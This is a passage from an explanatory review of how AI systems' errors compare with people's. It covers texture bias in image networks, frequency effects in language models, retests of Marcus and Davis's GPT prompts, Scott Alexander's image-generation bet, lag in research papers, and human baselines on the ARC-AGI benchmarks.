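The two networks missed largely the same pictures, but their errors were almost unrelated to people's. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not make more human-like errors on these pictures or on line drawings. They did on black silhouettes, but on ordinary photographs the more accurate networks made slightly less human-like errors.

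Kappa can reach 1 only if both test-takers have the same accuracy. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. Even if people had missed only pictures that the networks also missed, kappa would have been about 0.56. Unequal accuracy could therefore explain part of the gap between human pairs and human-network pairs.

Geirhos and colleagues treat a kappa near zero as evidence that two test-takers work in different ways, but not a high kappa as proof that the two work in the same way. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each test-taker gave.

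Language models can share errors too. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different companies gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The researchers suggest that the models had learned the same associations or had overlapping training data, but caution that they can't identify the mechanism from their evidence. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and some of the models' errors were on questions where the science was still changing.

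### Shape and texture

The pictures with mixed outlines and surfaces came from an earlier experiment. Many researchers believed that image networks recognise objects by their shape, building up from edges to parts such as wheels and then to whole cars. Other results suggested that texture, the pattern of a surface, mattered more. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the two ideas against each other. (CNN is short for convolutional neural network.)

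Researchers combined objects from some pictures with textures from others, using only pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. People saw each combined image for 300 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories, with instructions to click on what they saw and a reminder that there was no right answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

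The researchers suspected that ImageNet itself led networks to rely on texture, because a network can do well on it without using whole shapes. One network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of a dog, still had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%. Texture was thus a shortcut, much like the word "not" in the language tests.

To test this, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survived, but the textures no longer indicated the category. The patch network scored only 10.0% when trained and tested on these pictures. ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. Only the training pictures had changed, so most of the preference for texture must have come from the training data. The retrained network also did better with most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, but did worse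 with blurring.

Later networks moved towards the human preference. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes ViT-22B, a Google network trained on about four billion pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. One version chose the shape 87% of the time, the highest figure for any network at the time, compared with 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most networks. Another version had the most human-like errors of any network on a standard set of comparisons. ViT-22B differed from ResNet-50 in design, size and training data, so it's unclear from these results which of these made the difference.

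A stronger preference for shape does not always make a network's errors more human-like. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), researchers fine-tuned a ResNet on altered pictures. The network then chose shapes more often, but its errors became less consistent with people's. This result surprised the researchers, and it suggests that texture was only one of the ways the network differed from people.

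### Are the same items easy for both?

Errors can also be compared by how hard each item is for people. On ImageNet, this is difficult to judge from accuracy alone, because people often see a dog clearly but don't know its breed. *Image recognition accuracy* (Gordon, 2024) describes a measure from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that avoids this problem. Researchers showed people pictures for 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds and asked them to identify the object from 50 options. They defined a picture's difficulty as the shortest viewing time people needed to answer correctly.

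After more than 200,000 trials, the team found that most pictures in the existing tests were easy by this measure. Larger models had improved a lot on the easy pictures and less on the hard ones. A rising benchmark score could therefore hide slow progress on pictures that people need time to recognise. However, Simon Kornblith of the AI company Anthropic, who was not involved in the work, commented that the best systems were only a bit worse than people on the hard pictures.

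*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared how difficult people found test items with the errors that several families of language models made on them. The models did better on items that people found easy, but a model could still solve a hard problem and miss a simple one. Even the larger models, with more training to follow instructions, made errors at every level of difficulty, including the lowest.

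This matters because people usually assume that someone who can solve hard problems can be trusted with easy ones. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions and 98% of easy ones right. Its accuracy falls with difficulty, as a person's would, but it still makes 200 errors in 10,000 easy questions. A user who checks only the hard answers will miss all of them. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how often current models make such errors.

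### Common answers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out what errors to expect from language models based on how they learn. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had learned mainly by predicting the next word in text from the internet, a process called autoregression. The researchers predicted that such models would do better when the right answer was a common piece of text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer.

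Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule, which breaks the probability of an answer into two parts:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \propto P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first part of the formula measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. If a model could decode a secret code perfectly, only one answer would fit a coded message, however common or rare it was. If the decoding is slightly uncertain, several answers fit to some extent, and a common one can outweigh one that fits better. Suppose a coded word fits "owl" ten times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely at that point in the sentence. "Own" will then be 100 times more likely than "owl" to be the model's answer. The researchers use the formula to describe the problem and don't claim that models actually calculate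 the two parts.

They tested the idea on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" The answers came in three kinds:

- ordinary news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- grammatical but unlikely ones, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
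- the unlikely ones with their words shuffled

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. As expected, its errors also tended to replace unlikely text with more likely text. When the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence, GPT-4 often changed it back, so that "a very beige responsibility" became "a very big responsibility". With a less familiar shift of 10, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the message, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

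The researchers also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of the same difficulty. The table shows some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy (%) | Rare version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82 | Shift of 2 | 2 |
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters | 76 | Second letters | 3 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse order | 32 |
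| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |

Shift ciphers give the clearest contrast with people, since anyone who can decode a message by counting back one letter can also count back two. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and below 3% on the other 22. A shift of 1 is the usual first example of a cipher, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

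Other explanations fit the results less well. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending (82%) and descending (80%) order, and people ask for both about equally often, which suggests that reversing an order isn't harder in itself. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so the errors didn't come from an inability to spell the words. One result that doesn't quite fit the prediction is that GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on a shift of 13, which was by far the most common in the researchers' sample of internet text. They had no access to GPT-4's own training data, which may have had a different mix.

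Counting followed the same pattern. The researchers asked the models to count lists of 1 to 100 letters or words. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered "30" when there were 29. Large numbers are rarer in text, but longer lists are also harder to count, so the researchers compared common numbers with nearby, less common ones. Accuracy was much higher on the common numbers, although the lists were the same length on average.

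McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare answers and tasks are harder for these models, not that the models can't handle them. They could mostly use simple prompts for that comparison because they tested both versions of each task the same way.

### Did reasoning remove the pattern?

A year later, the same team tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and found that it did far better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). It joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters.

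o1 still did better when the answer was a common one. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Its near-equal scores on common and rare tasks were also hard to interpret, because it was almost always right on both. The researchers therefore made some tasks harder. When every word in the list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

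OpenAI reported how long o1's intermediate steps were but didn't show them to users. The model wrote much more when joining the second letters of words than the first letters, although it was nearly perfect at both. The extra steps apparently made up for the greater difficulty. The team suggests that o1 kept its preference for common text because its training probably still included a lot of next-word prediction.

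Simple counting errors have since become rare when models reason first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six recent models, which were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. Two Claude models made no errors in either condition, and the other four averaged 70.5% without reasoning. The test had only five items, too few to compare common answers with rare ones, and with high reasoning the models made hardly any errors that could show a preference for common answers.

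### From a difference to a prediction

The texture result is useful because it predicts which new pictures networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs will get wrong. They should do badly when a picture keeps an object's shape but loses its surface texture. In the 2018 experiments, their accuracy fell far below people's on silhouettes and further still on line drawings. Since the training pictures caused the preference for texture, the prediction needn't apply to a network trained on different ones.

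*Embers of Autoregression* also lets a tester predict how well a model will do on a question by estimating beforehand how common the answer is. The follow-up on o1 found the expected pattern in a new kind of model. The evidence for the cause is less direct than in the picture experiments by Geirhos's team, because nobody retrained a language model on text in which the answers were more or less common.

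Vasudevan and colleagues' review of ImageNet mistakes mostly describes the errors. They looked for pairs of categories that the network regularly confused, but most pairs came up only once or twice, so a list of past confusions does little to predict the next one. For some mistakes, they found a likely cause by looking up the most similar training pictures. For example, the network mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel, and the ten closest training pictures all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. This suggests that the network would also misclassify other tools in the same position, although the researchers didn't test this by changing the training pictures.

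Error consistency can predict errors without explaining them. With a kappa of 0.711, the pictures that ResNet-50 missed are a good guide to the ones that CORnet-S will miss. But this works only for pictures that one of the networks has already been tested on, and it does not predict how either would perform on a new kind of picture. Similarly, the finding of Zhou and colleagues gives users reason to expect some errors on easy questions, but no way to predict which questions.

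## Did old failures disappear when newer models were tested?

A list of a model's failures can go out of date because its makers can fix them in the next version. Researchers can check by giving a later model the items that an earlier one failed. The best-known retests used short passages that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote to expose errors in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

In January 2020, Marcus described his tests of GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so he gave it unfinished passages that called for a little reasoning. It gave a total of five trophies when one was added to two on a table, and 24 cookies when four plates held one each. It named a suitable language for people who grew up in Athens, Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai, but failed on four of five smaller places, including Trenton.

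Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency and its ability to stay on a topic. But its answers varied a lot between trials, and it scored only about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had designed. He took the results as a sign that researchers should consider investing in different approaches.

*is gpt 3 capable of reasoning*, a forum post, reports a very different result from an early retest, in which GPT-3 handled all of Marcus's examples well. However, its author had turned the examples into questions for the physicist Stephen Hawking, and the prompt described Hawking as a very smart man who answers correctly. Both the model and the prompting changed, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

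### The GPT-3 prompts

*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, August 2020) reported six new failures in tests of GPT-3, then a new model. In one passage, "you" absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half and removing the top. Asked where some clothes were after their owner had left them at the dry cleaner's, it replied, "I have a lot of clothes."

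OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran the prompts for them. They published all 157 runs in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The colleague ran most of the roughly 80 prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always picking the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

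They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably. They also warned other researchers against using the list as a benchmark.

The full list shows that GPT-3 had already given acceptable answers to at least two of the six prompts in the article. At the setting with randomness, it suggested taking the table apart to get it through the doorway. In the article, its answer about someone who stirs lemonade with a cigarette ended with the founding of a cremation association. At the other setting, the cigarette got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. If a later model passed these two prompts, that could be luck rather than improvement.

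### Two retests in June 2022

Scott Alexander retested both sets of prompts for *My Bet* with an improved version of GPT-3. He kept Marcus's exact wording, and also tried a similar example each time to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples to the training data. The model now counted three trophies and four cookies. It suggested taking the legs off the table and said the clothes were at the dry cleaner's.

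Alexander judged that the new model passed between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was. He gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts that GPT-3 had failed, with four clear passes, one clear failure and one half point. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer whose only clean suit is a bathing suit. The model's answer included the fact that a bathing suit isn't normal court dress, but also the suggestion that the lawyer could talk the court into accepting it. Alexander inferred that newer models correct most such failures within a year or two.

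Davis objected that Alexander had retested only items the old model got wrong. Such a test can find improvements, but it can't find items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore ran nearly the whole 2020 set through the improved model, including the old successes:

| Result | 2020 (157 runs) | 2022 (80 runs) |
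|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

Some answers got worse. In one prompt, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered "seven" in 2020, but the newer version answered "5".

The gain of five points is small, and with so few runs the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a substantial improvement. Davis and Marcus also noticed changes that the tally doesn't measure: the new answers were less bizarre, stuck to the subject and varied less, and the remaining errors were subtler.

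The marking was uncertain too. On Alexander's six prompts, Davis and Marcus recorded three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. They got almost the same answer as Alexander to the bathing suit prompt, but marked it as a failure. On the grape juice prompt, they got a different answer, that the mixture wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, and marked it as flawed.

### How retesting only failures can mislead

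Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 items correctly, and their errors are independent. B will be right on about 70% of the 30 items A got wrong, so it "fixes" about 21 of A's failures. It will also be wrong on about 30% of the 70 items A got right, which adds about 21 new failures.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| A wrong | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

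Someone who tests model B only on the items that model A failed will report that B fixed 70% of them, although B is no better than A. Likewise, A will correctly answer 21 of the 30 items that B failed.

The same model can appear to improve when it is retested. If its answers vary at random and it gets a certain prompt right half the time, a tester who sees it fail once has a 50% chance of seeing it pass on the next try. So when a published collection of failures is run again, the model will usually pass some of the prompts, even if it hasn't changed.

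This effect could explain much of Alexander's result on the six GPT-3 prompts. The improved model passed 50% of the full set. If it had the same chance on each of his six prompts, it would pass at least four of them about a third of the time. Marcus suggested in his reply that the result may have been a fluke.

The nine older prompts are better evidence of progress. If the newer model had been no better than GPT-2, which succeeded about 20.6% of the time, it would have had only about a 2% chance of passing five or more of the nine. This estimate is rough because the 20.6% comes from a different set of items. Marcus also accepted that models had improved from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and that the chance of a right answer on any given example had risen, but he denied that the underlying problems had gone away.

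### A three-year bet about pictures

Alexander's retest began with an argument about DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI had just introduced. The model drew the objects in a prompt well but often combined them wrongly. If a prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Such errors are failures of compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and their relations.

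Alexander thought that slightly better models would fix most of this. One of his readers, Vitor, thought that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world and that the problem would be far harder to solve. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published on Alexander's blog, gives the five prompts, which asked for:

- a stained glass picture set in a library, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
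- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. A prompt would pass if at least one picture was right in every detail, and Alexander would win if three prompts passed. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

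| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI (Alexander had counted 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| 1 June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

Alexander first claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen didn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as an attempt at a farmer. Another Google model, Parti, had passed two prompts. It also got a third right, but only on the eleventh picture, and the terms allowed only ten.

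After readers objected, Surge AI had ten people judge the Imagen pictures. Nine of the ten approved the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama, because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer. When the company also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, none mentioned a cathedral or a bell on the llama's tail. This was a useful check on Alexander's marking, because people who don't know what a picture is supposed to show can't read the missing details into it. He accepted the verdict and left the bet open.

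In January 2024, Surge AI had five people judge pictures from DALL-E 3 and a rival, Midjourney. Midjourney failed with all 50 of its pictures. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, but with very different reliability: nine of its ten cat pictures were right, and only two of its ten farmers. The bet's rule treats these as equal. It is also lenient, because a model that draws a scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing:

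$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

By June 2025 this leniency no longer mattered much. According to Alexander, ChatGPT 4o produced all five of its correct pictures on the first try. The only doubtful detail was whether the basketball was red or orange, and Gwern accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

### Did the winning model learn the skill or the prompts?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, published in July 2025, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but did not agree that image models had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company could also have made extra training pictures for problems it knew about. The model might then do well on those prompts without having a general solution.

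Marcus also tried new prompts on ChatGPT 4o. In one, he asked for a stage with five characters in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus said he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

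These failures show that the model hadn't mastered compositionality in general. They are weaker evidence that it had learned the bet's prompts from its training data, because the stage prompt is also much harder than those prompts. It has about twelve requirements, counting the figures, their odd features and their order, while the bet's prompts have roughly six or seven. A model that got each requirement right 90% of the time, independently, would draw a scene with six requirements correctly about 53% of the time and one with twelve about 28% of the time. It would fail the twelve-requirement prompt four times in a row in about 27% of cases, but it would pass that same prompt 96% of the time under the bet's rule of one success in ten tries.

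That calculation probably overstates the model's ability, because its errors on Marcus's prompt were similar each time and so were not independent. Alexander found a similar weakness when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key. The model couldn't get everything right.

Some evidence suggests that memorised prompts are not the explanation. Marcus reports that ChatGPT 4o handled a new prompt about as complicated as the ones in the bet, correctly drawing a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. DALL-E 3 got the llama and the raven wrong in all 20 attempts, about a year and a half after the prompts appeared, so publishing a prompt doesn't guarantee that later models will pass it. Still, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the prompts had some effect on 4o. A better test would have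 used new prompts of the same length and kind.

### Research papers and outdated failures

Researchers have also given later models whole tests that earlier ones did badly on. Bowman collected such results for Jia and Liang's test, which adds a distracting sentence to each SQuAD passage. The table gives F1 scores:

| Version of the test | ReasoNet, several networks combined (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
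|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Worst sentence added | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Random sentence added | 50 | 72 | 77 |

ReasoNet was the best system in the original study. In two years, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by about half, from 61 points to 31 with the worst distracting sentence and from 50 to 23 with a random one. But the weakness had not disappeared, as a random sentence still lowered XLNet's score by about 12 points, more than three times the drop for people.

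This comparison avoids the bias in Alexander's retest because the later models were given the same kind of test as ReasoNet, including items ReasoNet had answered correctly. The worst sentence differs from model to model, so the older model has no special disadvantage.

The improvement was larger on the Winograd schemas in SuperGLUE. BERT did slightly worse than chance on them, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, got 96% right. A paper that tested only BERT would greatly understate how well language models could tell what pronouns referred to by 2021.

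Bowman found that papers on older models were common. He took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference on language technology. Five studied only BERT, a model from 2018, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, the median lag was two years.

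Some delay is reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and researchers may choose an older model to reproduce an effect that others have seen in it. But Bowman points out that newer models such as DeBERTa worked in nearly the same way as BERT, so researchers could often have tested them with the same methods. Without those tests, readers of the recent literature will compare the successes of current models with the faults of older ones. Later papers make this worse when they cite an old failure without naming the model, as some did with Jia and Liang's result.

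He proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should make three things clear:

1. what kind of model failed
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models in that field
3. whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one

The rule applies only to failures. Bowman defends this limit by arguing that researchers usually check whether a success carries over to the next generation of models but rarely check whether a failure does. The rule would prevent many misleading citations, but finding out whether a newer model has the same fault would still require a retest.

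### Is the lag still a problem?

A much larger study suggests that it is. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They compared the models in each paper with the most capable one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They estimate that the gap was growing by about four points a year.

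The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave the date of testing, and the researchers had to estimate many of the other dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap is in the same direction in both groups, but the larger figure depends heavily on the estimated dates.

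An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Papers also often omitted details of elicitation. Only 21.2% of full-text papers about reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist that covers these settings and the model's version.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) reviews a much smaller set of 40 publications. The newest model named in each was typically about nine months old when the publication appeared, compared with a lag of two to three years in Bowman's samples. Even so, in most of the publications, at least one of the tested model families had already been replaced by newer models. The publications weren't a random sample, so the nine-month figure may not hold for research in general.

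These studies measure how old or weak the tested models are, not how often later papers cite failures that newer models have fixed. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a result from an older or weaker model can still be true. They didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the reported failures would disappear with a better model.

### What a fair retest would look like

A fair retest includes every item from the original test, even those the old model passed. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview all 105 problems that he and Scott Aaronson had given a year earlier to GPT-4 with two software tools. The new model still often had trouble with problems involving spatial reasoning.

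The tester then compares the number of items the new model fixed with the number it newly failed. If the two models are equally good, each item that changes is as likely to be fixed as newly failed. In the earlier example, the split was 21 to 21, so there was no sign of progress. If the new model had fixed 30 items and newly failed 10, the probability of a split at least that uneven between equally good models would be about 0.2%.

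The retest also needs fresh items that the model's makers could not have seen. Davis and Aaronson published their problems with the answers in 2023, so o1-preview's training data could have included them. Testers should run both models on the fresh items, if the old model is still available, because these items may be harder or easier than the published ones. If the new model beats the old one by 25 points on the published items but by only 5 on the fresh ones, much of its apparent progress probably comes from having the published items in its training data, or from training aimed at them.

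New test items can exaggerate a model's failures if the tester picks them after seeing the answers. Davis described the new prompts in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and said he had left out about ten runs of one story that GPT-3 got right. Testers can avoid this bias by writing all the items before running any and reporting every result.

Testers should run each item several times on each model, with the same number of attempts and equally careful elicitation for every model. They should report how often each model succeeds, as Surge AI did for DALL-E 3, because nine correct pictures out of ten is a very different result from two out of ten.

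Finally, the tester should fix the scoring rules before seeing any answers. The bet's cat prompt was ambiguous about whether the cat or the man should wear the top hat, and the terms didn't specify how red the basketball had to be. Davis and Marcus's marking also seems to have shifted between their two tests. In one prompt, someone stirs lemonade with a napkin, and the model has to say what goes wrong. In 2020, they passed an answer in which the napkin disintegrated and the person had to use their fingers to get sugar off their hands, but in 2022 they failed one in which the napkin fell apart and got all over the person's shirt. Markers who don't know which model wrote an answer can still be inconsistent, but they can't favour either model.

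## Do new tests that people find easy still defeat the models?

Some researchers build new benchmarks from tasks that people find easy and current models fail. The best known are the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since added two more.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

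Chollet argued that skill at a task, which is what a high score shows, is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data. A program that has played millions of games of Go can beat any person at Go and still be useless at a new board game that a child learns in ten minutes. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills.

This requires tasks that the test-taker hasn't practised. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Suppose that in three pairs, red and blue blocks float in the first grid and lie along the bottom in the second. If the new grid has a green block near the top, the solver should draw it at the bottom, even though no example contained one.

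Memorising should not help, because each puzzle has its own rule and the organisers keep the official test puzzles private. The puzzles contain no words or facts about the world. They rely only on ideas people acquire early in life, for example that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

But training on similar puzzles can help a lot. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained only on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first test and about 17% on the second test. The network can only solve coloured-grid puzzles, so its 76% reflects the kind of narrow skill that Chollet wanted to exclude.

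Large models have also seen ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as rows of numbers, wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. The foundation believes models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, by accident or by design. To do it by design, a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The colour codes are good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but they don't show how much this raised its score.

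### The first two tests

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, lasted longer than most benchmarks. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest score in 2024 was 53.5%, from a method that continues training a network on each puzzle's examples before it answers. The biggest change came with OpenAI's reasoning models, one of which, o3, scored about 76% in December 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, matching the previous best.

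ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids, but its rules take several steps to work out. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists the benchmark's first-year results. The contest winner got 24%, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37.6%, and a system that had Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly got 54%, at $30 per puzzle. By July 2026, Opus 5 had reached 90.4%.

### What the human scores mean

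ARC Prize's leaderboard lists human scores of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that these figures measure different things, so the higher score doesn't mean that people find the second test easier. The 98% is the score of one person who attempted 100 puzzles. The 100% means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, or part of it. No single person is known to have solved them all.

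The average test-taker scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's website. The forum post estimates 53% or lower for the puzzles used to rank AI systems, because an average of about 4.8 people solved each one. A system that scores 70% is well above the average test-taker but below the leaderboard's human figure of 100%.

The rule of two solvers also lets in some puzzles that most people can't do. Suppose only one person in nine can solve a certain puzzle, and nine people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

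$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^9 - 9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{9}\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^8 \approx 0.26$$

About a quarter of such puzzles would pass the check. The payment scheme may also have lowered the average. Testers earned $5 for each success in a 90-minute session, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting with them.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough human figures for ARC-AGI-1 in *H-ARC*. They had 1,729 online workers attempt puzzles from the public sets, usually five each, with three tries per puzzle. People solved 76.2% of the training puzzles on average and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. About a quarter of the workers on the evaluation puzzles left early, so the evaluation average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how they would have done on the rest.

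For 790 of the 800 puzzles (98.8%), at least one person found the solution. LeGris and colleagues treat this as a sign of human competence and the average scores as performance, which also depends on pay and effort. But different people solved different puzzles, and only 33.8% of workers on the evaluation set solved every puzzle they tried, so the 98.8% doesn't describe what any one person can do.

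### How the errors differed

LeGris and colleagues compared people's mistakes with those of two language-model systems from 2024. The better system had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and vote on their outputs, and it solved 42% of the evaluation puzzles in two tries. Of the 400 puzzles, people solved 225 that the system did not, and the system solved two that people did not. This comparison favours people, because a puzzle counted as solved by people if anyone in a group of about ten got it right.

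People's wrong answers had basic faults more often than the two systems' did. On the evaluation puzzles, 26.5% of people's failed attempts had a grid of the wrong size, compared with 8% to 10% for the systems. People were also more likely to submit a copy of a grid they had been looking at.

When the size was right, people and machines both got about 19% of the cells wrong on average. Human and machine answers to the same puzzle differed in about 25% of cells, which the researchers take as evidence of different kinds of error. But two people's wrong answers might differ just as much, and the 25% is hard to interpret without knowing how much they do.

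A second try raised people's average from 47.8% to 60.2%, but raised the GPT-4o system's score only from 38.5% to 42.0%. The researchers conclude that people are better at correcting themselves. But people knew their first answer was wrong before they tried again, while the GPT-4o system's tries were the top answers in its vote, so the comparison doesn't show how the model would have done with the same feedback.

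### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal, so they have to experiment to work out how to win, then use that knowledge in later levels that combine several mechanisms.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level completed, it is

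$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

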